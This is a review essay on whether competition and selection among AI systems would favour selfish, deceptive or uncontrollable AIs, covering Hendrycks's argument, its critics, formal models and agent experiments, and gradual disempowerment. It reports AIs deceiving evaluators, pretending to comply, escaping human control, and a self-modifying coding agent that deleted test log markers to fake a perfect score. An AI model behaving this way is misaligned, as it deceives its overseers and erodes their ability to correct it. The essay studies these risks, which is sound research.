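Hendrycks argues that morality would keep humans safe from AIs only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Someone who gave each condition an independent 80% chance would be only 51% confident that all three hold. He adds that an AI trying to maximise total happiness might replace people with machines that produce more happiness from the same resources.

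### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, consciences and institutions, although he thinks each has gaps and recommends combining them. Training can reward good behaviour, and an AI could settle moral questions by simulating a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. An artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, could restrain the AI when nobody is watching. Inspecting the AI's internal workings might reveal hidden plans. He thinks honesty alone would not be enough, because an AI might sincerely believe a dangerous plan was safe.

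Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan" to govern dealings among many AIs, a coalition of AIs and people that stops any member from exploiting the rest. It would work only while no single AI was stronger than the others combined, and its AI members might conspire against the people. He also recommends regulation modelled on civil aviation, more safety research and cooperation among states to remove competitive pressure. He argues that governments should not grant AIs rights for several decades, because rights would make people less able to decide which systems continue.

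In his slides, Hendrycks contrasts this approach with the fear of a singleton. He expects many AIs and a slow erosion of human control, and he treats some misalignment as inevitable but not necessarily fatal. But a Leviathan that reliably restrained everyone in the world would still be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 with a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen could not see why the paper gave him so much confidence. Cowen wrote that biology and economics are full of formal models of competition, so someone who thought the future of the world was at stake should build one. He also objected to two of the examples Hendrycks used to show how incentives can backfire. He thought the story of a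 Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for saving them was too odd to generalise from, and that the story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a bounty was probably false.

He asked for a model with two features. One was that people, at least at first, will reproduce the AIs they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so they may not choose ruthless AIs either.

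Some illustrative numbers show how much could depend on this. Suppose honest systems keep their numbers, while systems that cheat their users multiply by 1 + a each period. Owners catch a proportion d of the cheats each period and delete them. The cheats then multiply by (1 − d) × (1 + a), so they spread only if

d < a / (1 + a)

If cheating gives a 5% advantage, cheats decline once owners catch more than 4.8% of them each period. With a 50% advantage, owners must catch more than a third. Cowen's optimism is justified if customers notice bad behaviour and care about it. Hendrycks doubts they would notice, and cites Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Customers also have less reason to look for cheating that harms somebody else, such as an AI that deceives a regulator on its owner's behalf.

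Cowen also suggested applying contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. Suppose a job produces 100 if the agent works hard, which costs the agent 30, and 60 if it shirks, which costs it 10. If the agent pays a fixed fee of 50 and keeps what it produces, it gains 20 by working hard and nothing by shirking. Economists have shown that such contracts can achieve the best possible result if the agent is indifferent to risk. But an AI that owns nothing cannot pay a fee or bear a loss, and a contract is useful only while someone can enforce it.

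*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, repeats his argument that competition would spread AIs that expand their influence at people's expense. His 2024 slides contain no model of the kind Cowen wanted, but others, including Harris, have since begun to build them. The model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes Cowen's first feature, because people in it can restore failed AI systems or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they like. Selection then favours aligned behaviour only if people direct this help accurately enough. It can also favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed AIs, because a mixed population may grow faster over the long run in a risky environment.

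### Breeders and wild animals

In 2025, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published the most detailed reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AIs satisfy Lewontin's conditions but argue that the conditions are too weak to support his conclusion. Godfrey-Smith had proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately traits pass to offspring and how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. Bacteria in a flask are near one end of this space, far from empires that grow at different rates without having clear offspring.

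Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs greatly from standard cases of natural selection. Developers borrow freely from rival systems, which tangles lines of descent, and they often replace a design wholesale instead of changing it slightly. Most importantly, people with foresight produce the variants and choose among them.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. This selection has been intense, but it has favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a minimal sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI, and then predicts selfish AIs from what blind selection does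 in the wild.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection in his appendix. He argued that competition forces AI developers to select whatever keeps them in business. If a careful developer removes a profitable but selfish trait, another will keep it. He therefore saw little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and thought nearly all commercial AI development could count as natural selection.

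This is a good answer if selfish systems are more profitable, but whether they are is the point in dispute. Boudry and Friederich give cases where competition rewarded safety. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed poor security at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

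However, both industries had strict regulators, and airline passengers have an obvious interest in their own safety. Hendrycks cites the 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over 20 years as an argument for regulating AI in the same way. The example therefore supports his proposal as well as Boudry and Friederich's objection. They acknowledge that AI would be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its developers understand it less well.

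### What Boudry and Friederich grant

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. Over many generations, such AIs would probably come to resist control and seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out that someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or that AIs might escape by accident.

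They also say that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe. An army could breed lethal AIs while controlling every step of their reproduction, much as some people breed dogs to fight. They set aside the separate argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to survive in order to achieve it, so their reassurance covers only one route to dangerous AI.

Deception is the hardest case for the comparison with dogs. A dog cannot work out which traits its breeder wants and fake them, but an advanced AI might. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish to do this, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the developers noticing.

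The charge of circularity is fair, but selection can spread a trait without having caused it. The influence-seeking systems that Christiano feared could arise in training for other reasons, then become the majority by passing tests slightly more often than honest ones. Boudry and Friederich would not call this Darwinian, because nothing builds up from one generation to the next, but this kind of sorting would be just as dangerous as Darwinian selection.

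### Selected, selected blindly, selected for selfishness

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates three claims. The claim that selection acts on AI systems survives, and both sides accept it.

This selection is not generally blind, at least while people decide which systems to build and keep. But a person can choose carefully on one trait and be blind to another, like Price's prospector with the silver. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potato breeders, who did not understand genetics, sometimes produced poisonous varieties. The breeders were selecting deliberately, though not for poison, and people could still have eaten those potatoes.

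The claim that selection favours selfishness holds only in Hendrycks's broad sense of the word. AIs that take over human work will probably spread, which is selfish by his definition. Nobody has shown that competition in general favours AIs that value their own survival above human interests. Whether it does depends on whether such AIs perform better, and on how often people detect and remove them.

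*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, against Hendrycks, that people select AI for usefulness and so make it submissive and prone to flattery. On this view, the danger is that AIs will confirm people's false beliefs and unhealthy emotions. Hendrycks had also predicted flattery, since people reward answers that agree with their existing views. He would call a flattering AI selfish because it spreads at its users' expense, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

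Humans could lose control, as they do in Critch's story of automated companies, even if Hendrycks is wrong that evolution tends to produce selfishness. The risk therefore depends more on his premise about competition than on the one about selfishness.

### The exchange in 2026

Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He thought writers on AI risk had neglected selection, although it is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as living things. He found it a firmer basis for concern than the argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself, which relies on disputed assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected.

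Biologists and philosophers were by then also debating "evolvable AI". *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), an experiment with language models, cites several contributions to the debate. One warned of a new major transition in evolution, biologists' term for events such as the origin of multicellular life. A response argued that evolvable AI was domesticated and "not yet a Darwinian threat". The reply to Boudry called the threat "too grave to be left to intuition", which recalls Cowen's complaint about Hendrycks. Another paper argued that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous.

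### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim than Hendrycks, which they call substrate-needs convergence. It concerns machinery that learns and can make all its own parts without human help. They argue that such machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if its first generation was friendly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Machines and living things need different physical conditions.
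2. The machinery's parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and any effect that helps the parts to persist or multiply will become more common.
3. A control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of these effects, because its sensors and computing power are limited.
4. Over time, the uncorrected effects will therefore shift the environment towards what machines need and humans cannot survive.

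Unlike Hendrycks's argument, Landry and Ellen's does not depend on competition between firms or a selfish AI. They argue that selection acts on the machinery's parts, and that greater intelligence does not help with control, because more computing requires more parts, which create more effects to control.

A critic in an online discussion with Ellen offered India's cattle as a counterexample. Most Hindus have refused to eat cows for a very long time, although people are more intelligent than cows and could use the meat. The critic argued that a civilisation of AIs might likewise keep a custom of sparing living things and back it with many independent safeguards. Ellen answered that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that almost every machine would have to observe the custom. The critic accepted that the selection pressure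 was real but saw no proof that it must always win. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted, but not proved, that control would fail.

The third step is the weakest. A control system can keep a few quantities within safe limits without tracking every effect, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking each air molecule. Landry and Ellen would have to show that no manageable set of quantities, such as temperature, oxygen and the amount of land machines occupy, would be enough to protect people. Ellen's best reply is that machinery that keeps learning will change in ways its original safeguards were not designed for.

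Control could fail in any given year without being certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure stayed at one in a million a year, failure within ten million years would be about 99.995% likely. But if the chance began at one in a million a year and halved every century as safeguards improved, the total risk over all future time would be about 0.02%. Landry and Ellen therefore need an argument that the yearly risk cannot keep falling.

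## What do mathematical models of AI evolution show?

In April 2026, Harris published the kind of formal model that Cowen asked for. He proves theorems about AIs that design their own successors and presents no data on real systems.

### A tree of designs

In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population wanders among a fixed set of types and may return to one it has left. An AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself after a single generation. The space of possible programs is also vast. A program that fits in a terabyte of memory could take any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion forms, nearly all of which would crash or do nothing useful. Harris therefore arranges programs on an infinite branching tree, in which every program leads only to new ones. The population changes by the rule

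yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- yₙ(t) is the amount of program n running in generation t.
- fₘ is the fitness of program m, meaning the computing power that people give to its descendants.
- Qₙₘ is the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor.
- Σₘ adds up the contributions of all possible parents m.

People control f because they own the computers. They might set it by an AI's score on a task, or by talking to the AI and judging how useful it seems. They don't control Q, because what a program proposes depends on the program.

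In Harris's model, fitness need not rise, because programs can produce successors less fit than themselves, and this loss can exceed the gain from selection. The transmission term in Price's equation allows for this. In the simplest example, each program proposes exactly one successor, so people have nothing to choose between and fitness may fall towards zero.

### Success over many generations

A program that does well itself may have descendants that do badly. Suppose two programs start with equal amounts of computing power. Program A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's line has 1.5 times as much computing power as B's. After four generations, B's line has 1.73 times its starting amount, compared with 1.5 times for A's, and its lead keeps growing.

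Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent:

gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end

Zₙ(s) is the total size of program n's line after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 1.2 for B.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. So if every line has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent drops below that of the original program ends up with a negligible share, even if it does well for a while. Comparing A and B after one generation would therefore lead to picking the wrong winner.

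### How locking makes fitness rise

Fitness rises reliably if the population cannot lose a good design. Harris's condition for this, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of proposing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to the highest value that the tree allows, and almost the whole population ends up close to that value. Locked programs provide the accurate inheritance that Yudkowsky thought firms lacked, while unlocked programs continue to produce new designs.

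A weaker condition is that each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Average fitness may then fluctuate forever, but its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the best reachable value. If η is 10%, the mean is guaranteed to be only a tenth of that value.

Without an upper bound on fitness, a new design may be so successful that it swamps every earlier locked copy, even though most of its successors are useless. Useless programs can then repeatedly make up much of the population, while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

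These theorems describe what happens after unlimited time. They don't estimate how many generations convergence takes, so they cannot show whether it would happen within a few rounds of AI development.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of a part from genuine capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that programs pass the two on independently. With locking and bounded fitness, capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values, because their sum can reach its maximum only if each does.

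A small example with invented numbers shows the process. Three designs copy themselves exactly, and the honest one starts with 98% of the population.

| Design | Capability + deception = fitness | Share at start | After 10 generations | After 21 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and honest | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 98% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| Less capable and deceptive | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
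| Capable and deceptive | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 1% | 8.5% | 51.2% | 98.4% |

Capable deceivers are in the majority after 21 generations, although they are no more useful than the honest design they replace. People could reverse this change by finding and deleting more than a fifth of the capable deceivers in each generation.

The outcome is worse if capability and deception compete for the same effort, which rules out the third design, the one with both. The less capable deceiver then becomes the majority after 58 generations. Evaluators would see the average score rise from 1.2 towards 1.3 while real capability fell from 1.2 towards 1.0. Harris assumes that capability and deception are independent, which may make his result more favourable to users.

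A population of AI programs may be dangerous even if it converges on high fitness. Harris shows that the average benefit to people also converges if it changes smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, a tiny remaining share of such programs may outweigh all the good ones.

### What Harris leaves out

The AIs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an old one, so the model leaves out the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich described.

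Some of these omissions probably make the model too optimistic. If AIs could share what they learned, a trick for fooling evaluators could spread between lines of descent as well as within them. An AI that could see which successors people funded could design its own successors to resemble them.

The model also leaves out people's ability to learn from experience, which makes it too pessimistic. A locked copy keeps its fitness forever, so evaluators it has fooled once stay fooled. Real evaluators might discover the deception and stop funding it.

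### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task instead of on human judgement. He concedes that AIs could still reward hack, scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to capture. But he argues that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, provide a way to test this proposal. In their model, agents choose between two actions, and the environment rewards one of them with a certain probability. A population grows fastest if the share of its members who take each action equals the probability that the environment rewards it. In their main simulation that probability changes from 40% to 60%, and only one agent in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. They measured how long the population took to remove 99% of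 the resulting loss of growth, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories:

- With selection alone, it took about 145 generations.
- If agents also learned and passed on what they had learned, it took 22.
- If agents also tried out a new variant of themselves in each generation, it took 6.2.

These figures support Yudkowsky's view that intelligent redesign is much faster than blind selection, but the assumptions favour that result. The calculation assumes that learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in every generation and that every new variant moves in the right direction.

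Lo and Zhao then give the agents' evaluator a mistaken target. The agents approach it as fast as they would approach the right one, and more searching gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by the real environment can still correct the population if some agents already behave correctly, but the correction may be very slow. A target that is nearly right does less harm but takes longer to correct. If the evaluator's target is 55% when the right answer is 60%, correct agents have a growth advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population, compared with about 114 if their rivals had stayed at 40%.

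The evaluator in this model applies a fixed criterion without error, and nobody deceives it, but the criterion is wrong. Removing human judgement would therefore remove only one reason why selection might favour bad behaviour.

An agent has also defeated a test in practice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One descendant got a perfect score by deleting the log markers that the test used to detect false claims about using tools. Anyone who trusted the score would have been misled, so reward hacking and deceiving people are less distinct than Harris suggests.

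His proposal is most convincing for tasks where faking success is very hard, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Selection on such tasks would give AIs no reason to flatter anyone, but it would not favour honesty or concern for people either, because the tasks test neither. Much of what people want from AI is also hard to measure, as Christiano argued, so developers who ignored their customers' opinions would probably lose business to those who did not.

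### Penalties for misbehaviour

The alternative is to keep human judgement and punish AIs that fail it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also by Lo and Zhao, compares four types of AI under such a policy. A self-directed AI uses all its resources to copy itself. A compliant AI uses some of them to help people. A third type only pretends to comply, and a fourth copies itself through channels that people do not control. People allow fewer copies of any AI they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10% of cases.

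In the paper's example, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of the maximum.

| Reduction in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
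| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Compliance spreads fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Weaker penalties don't deter self-directed AIs. Stronger ones hurt compliant AIs that people have misjudged, while pretenders escape punishment entirely. The upper limit comes from these mistakes, and with the same costs it disappears if people misjudge fewer than about 5.6% of cases. The example therefore favours better evaluation over harsher punishment.

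### Failures that hit every copy

Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault may disable them all. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, explain why this changes what selection favours. Suppose that in 80% of generations only copies that complete their task can reproduce, and in the other 20% only copies that follow a rule of conduct can. A copy that always pursues the task has the best individual chance of reproducing, 80%, but a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the rule matters. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, although a copy's average chance of reproducing is then only 68%. Hanson had made a similar point about gambles that threaten a whole lineage.

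A company that tests AIs only on tasks would therefore favour the type that fails elsewhere. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks to see whether experience could teach them a suitable balance. The results suggested that the training target and memory of past experience both matter, but the researchers do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

The same reasoning explains why a mixture of helpful and self-directed AIs can grow fastest in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of generations, helping people uses 10% of an AI's resources, and people restore only the copies that helped them. If the AIs cannot restore themselves, the fastest-growing lineage helps people 20% of the time, which is the failure rate divided by the share of resources that helping uses. Once the AIs can restore themselves about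 a fifth as well as people can, the fastest-growing lineage never helps people.

Good behaviour that people impose by force may also fade when the controls end. If people then support all AIs alike, and helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, assumed here to equal one human generation.

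Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, people's support made AIs helpful enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. All these figures depend on parameters that the authors chose, and nobody has measured the real values. The models also share two authors and one basic framework, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

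### Selection among language-model agents

Other researchers have applied selection to strategies and choices made by real language models, usually in simple games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) called for simulations of selection pressure and for research into which ideas from evolutionary game theory apply to AI agents.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alongside classic computer strategies, into seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. The models made almost 32,000 decisions. In one tournament the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random, to bring the contest closer to biological evolution, but they still described it as heavily stylised.

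*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a more market-like setting, in which 512 users each choose an AI model and give it a general attitude. The resulting assistants play games in groups of 4 or 64 in which individual and common interests conflict, and less successful users copy more successful ones. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, no type took over completely, and the population fluctuated around a stable mixture.

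Results on cooperation differ. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the better-scoring strategies replace others in a population of 12. The models' bias towards cooperation survived. The paper notes that this appears to conflict with a study of hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

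The size of the population can determine which model selection favours. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players contribute to a common fund and risk a loss if it falls short of a target. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which contributed least and gained at the expense of its group-mates. Groups chosen this way reached the target less often than groups using a model picked at random. In a larger population, a player that contributes little can do better than the rest of its group but worse than members of a more generous group. Once the population had seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead.

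But larger populations did not help when the risk was low, and weakening selection or removing a candidate could change the winner. Such experiments show which of a few available models wins under particular rules. They are examples of sorting and do not show what new traits competition would produce.

How selection would act is also an unreliable guide to how models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models with a standard evolutionary simulation. As the stakes rose, the models as a group became more cooperative, while cheating came to dominate the simulated population. The models were fixed, and the experiment did not remove the ones that earned less.

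*Evolving Deception* (2026) is the experiment closest to Harris's worry about deception. Language-model agents competed and revised their strategies over several generations. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of a Qwen model rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often and more seriously. When the rules did not mention deception, the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 6% to 48%, and the paper's measure of its deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78. More deception did not always lead to more wins. When the rules allowed it, GPT-5 deceived slightly more than Qwen but won less often. The experiment shows that deception can help agents win a contest, but the agents improved by rewriting their own strategies, so it does not show that deceptive systems would displace honest ones among customers who can switch.

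## How does gradual disempowerment differ from Darwinian competition?

Formal models such as Harris's describe which AI systems will spread, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about the institutions around those systems. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do because they have always needed people's labour, attention and consent. If AI can supply the same things for less, these institutions will no longer need people and may stop treating them well, even if no AI seizes power or wants it.

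The group includes David Krueger, who had written with Critch on AI delegation, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Later that year, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position*. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* has since explained it to a general audience using an imaginary hammer maker whose robots outwork its staff while AI agents run the office.

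People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or refuse to buy something. They also influence them without trying, because a company fails if it can't find workers and a government fails if nobody will work for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and their customers can pay for it because they also work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may compete with people in nearly all thinking work, and wages would then no longer be the main way money reaches households.

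Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures in this direction. As Critch and Hanson had argued, firms that keep close human oversight would lose business, and copying a machine worker costs far less than educating a person. Employing people also involves minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules, while using software brings few such costs. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes automating it even more attractive.

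Wages might give no early warning of disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise while machines do part of the work, then collapse before machines can do all of it.

The paper separates relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom had distinguished a shrinking share from extinction. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that only people need.

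### Culture

The account of culture is the most evolutionary part of the paper. It treats ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, each variant has needed human carriers. Customs that helped their carriers often spread, and harmful ones could do only limited damage, because a community that ruined itself lost out to others. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, published in January 2026, Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that believed in neither violence nor sex. (A crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them, so the case shows one group defeating another more clearly than it shows a bad custom failing by itself.)

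If AIs write, recommend and eventually consume much of culture, an idea could spread even if it harmed every human community that held it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

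AI could also speed up cultural change. A system that tests huge numbers of messages will find those that exploit people's weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist them. Even without this, people could lose their influence over culture while producing more of it than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

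*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole decline begins with culture, because culture is where people form the values that guide how they vote and regulate markets. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014. Even if the claim is right, those algorithms rank what people write, so they are a weaker test of the argument than a culture produced by machines would be.

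### The state

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive to them. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt.

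AI could replace people in each of these roles. A government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, watch and control the population with automated systems, and let software draft and interpret laws until citizens could no longer understand them without help. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. He also expected citizens living on state payments to campaign full time for larger ones, which would make politics less stable and give governments another reason to take power away from voters.

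States that rely on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test of gradual disempowerment. Rulers who tax their citizens little have less reason to consult them, and can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on their citizens' living standards while giving them little say in politics. The oil states are therefore better evidence for a loss of influence than for a loss of income. They also don't show that an established democracy would decline, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

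### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't rely on governments to regulate the market or on public opinion to restrain governments, because the influence these systems have on one another can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway politicians and the public. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and success would bring them more money to spend on further campaigns.

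Repairing one institution can also strain another. If a government replaces lost wages with regular payments, people still have an income but come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they see and hear. If voters get more direct power over the government, a distorted culture can do more damage through their votes.

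### An economy ten times larger

Suppose output grows tenfold over 20 years while the human share of income falls from 60%, roughly labour's share today, to 10%. The last column continues the same trends for another 20 years. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human income | 60 | 100 | 167 |
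| Human share | 60% | 10% | 1.7% |

Human income rises by two thirds in the first 20 years, or about 2.6% a year. Most people would consider these good years, even though humans' economic weight falls to a sixth of what it was.

The loss appears wherever people compete with other buyers. If everyone spends the same fraction of income on land, people's share of the land falls from 60% to 10%. The loss also appears in politics. With a 30% tax on all income, people at first pay 18 of the government's 30 units of revenue. After 20 years they pay 30 of 300. If they all refused to pay, the government would still have 270, nine times its original revenue.

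Whether people could still afford food depends on prices. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output. If that percentage stayed constant, people could pay it easily with a 10% share of output and barely with 1.7%, but they could not pay it 20 years later, when their share would be 0.3%. The commenter expected the percentage to fall as the economy grew, and if it fell as fast as the human share, food would remain affordable. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute if the price of something essential keeps rising faster than human income, which in this example grows by only 2.6% a year.

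Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if food stayed cheap, because people would no longer be able to direct most of the world's resources, and much of the economic growth might go into computing for purposes that matter to nobody. They consider that an enormous loss of human potential.

The example counts only labour's 60% as human income today, but people also own the companies that receive the rest. If people owned the machines and collected the profits, total human income would rise from 100 to 1,000. The example describes disempowerment only if people lose control of the other 90%, and critics of the paper doubt that they would.

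### Four points of comparison

| | Darwinian version (Hendrycks) | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | AI systems, and the firms and armies that use them | None required, though firms, states and ideas compete in parts of the account |
| Must AIs copy themselves or be selfish? | Some must spread faster than others, and Hendrycks predicts that selfish ones will | No |
| Could each AI be aligned with its user? | Perhaps at first, but competition would favour others | Yes |
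| What would count as evidence? | Harmful traits becoming more common from one generation of AIs to the next | Institutions serving people less well as they depend on them less |

Gradual disempowerment, unlike Darwinian competition, doesn't require rivals for selection to act on. A world government without rivals could still neglect its citizens if it taxed machines and used machines as police. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses competition mainly to explain why institutions adopt AI and why those that hold back lose ground. Critch's Production Web, in which automated firms stop needing people, already contained the economic part of the argument.

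The two accounts overlap in the case of competition between states, which used to favour treating citizens well. Suppose half of the world economy belongs to states that invest in their citizens, and that these states grow by 3% a year while the rest grow by 2%. After a century, the investing states have 73% of the total. If AI makes citizens' skills worthless, the investment becomes a pure cost. If this reverses the growth rates, the investing states go from half of the total to 27% after a century. In Price's equation, the covariance between good treatment and growth has changed from positive to negative.

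A program that assesses taxes could help to disempower people without copying itself or wanting anything. Hendrycks's broad definition would still count it as selfish if it displaced human staff and spread to other offices, but calling it selfish doesn't help explain how people lose power. The program can also do exactly what the tax office asks, in which case the misalignment is between the office and the public.

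Experiments on AI agents would therefore reveal little about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AIs make, the amount AIs spend without supervision, the complexity of laws, and AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. He thinks the subtlest way to lose control is to let AIs shape the list of options, because people would not know what the AIs had left out. These measures need interpretation. For example, people may override an AI less often because its advice has improved.

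*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the change may start with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects systematically different values, important work could drift from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

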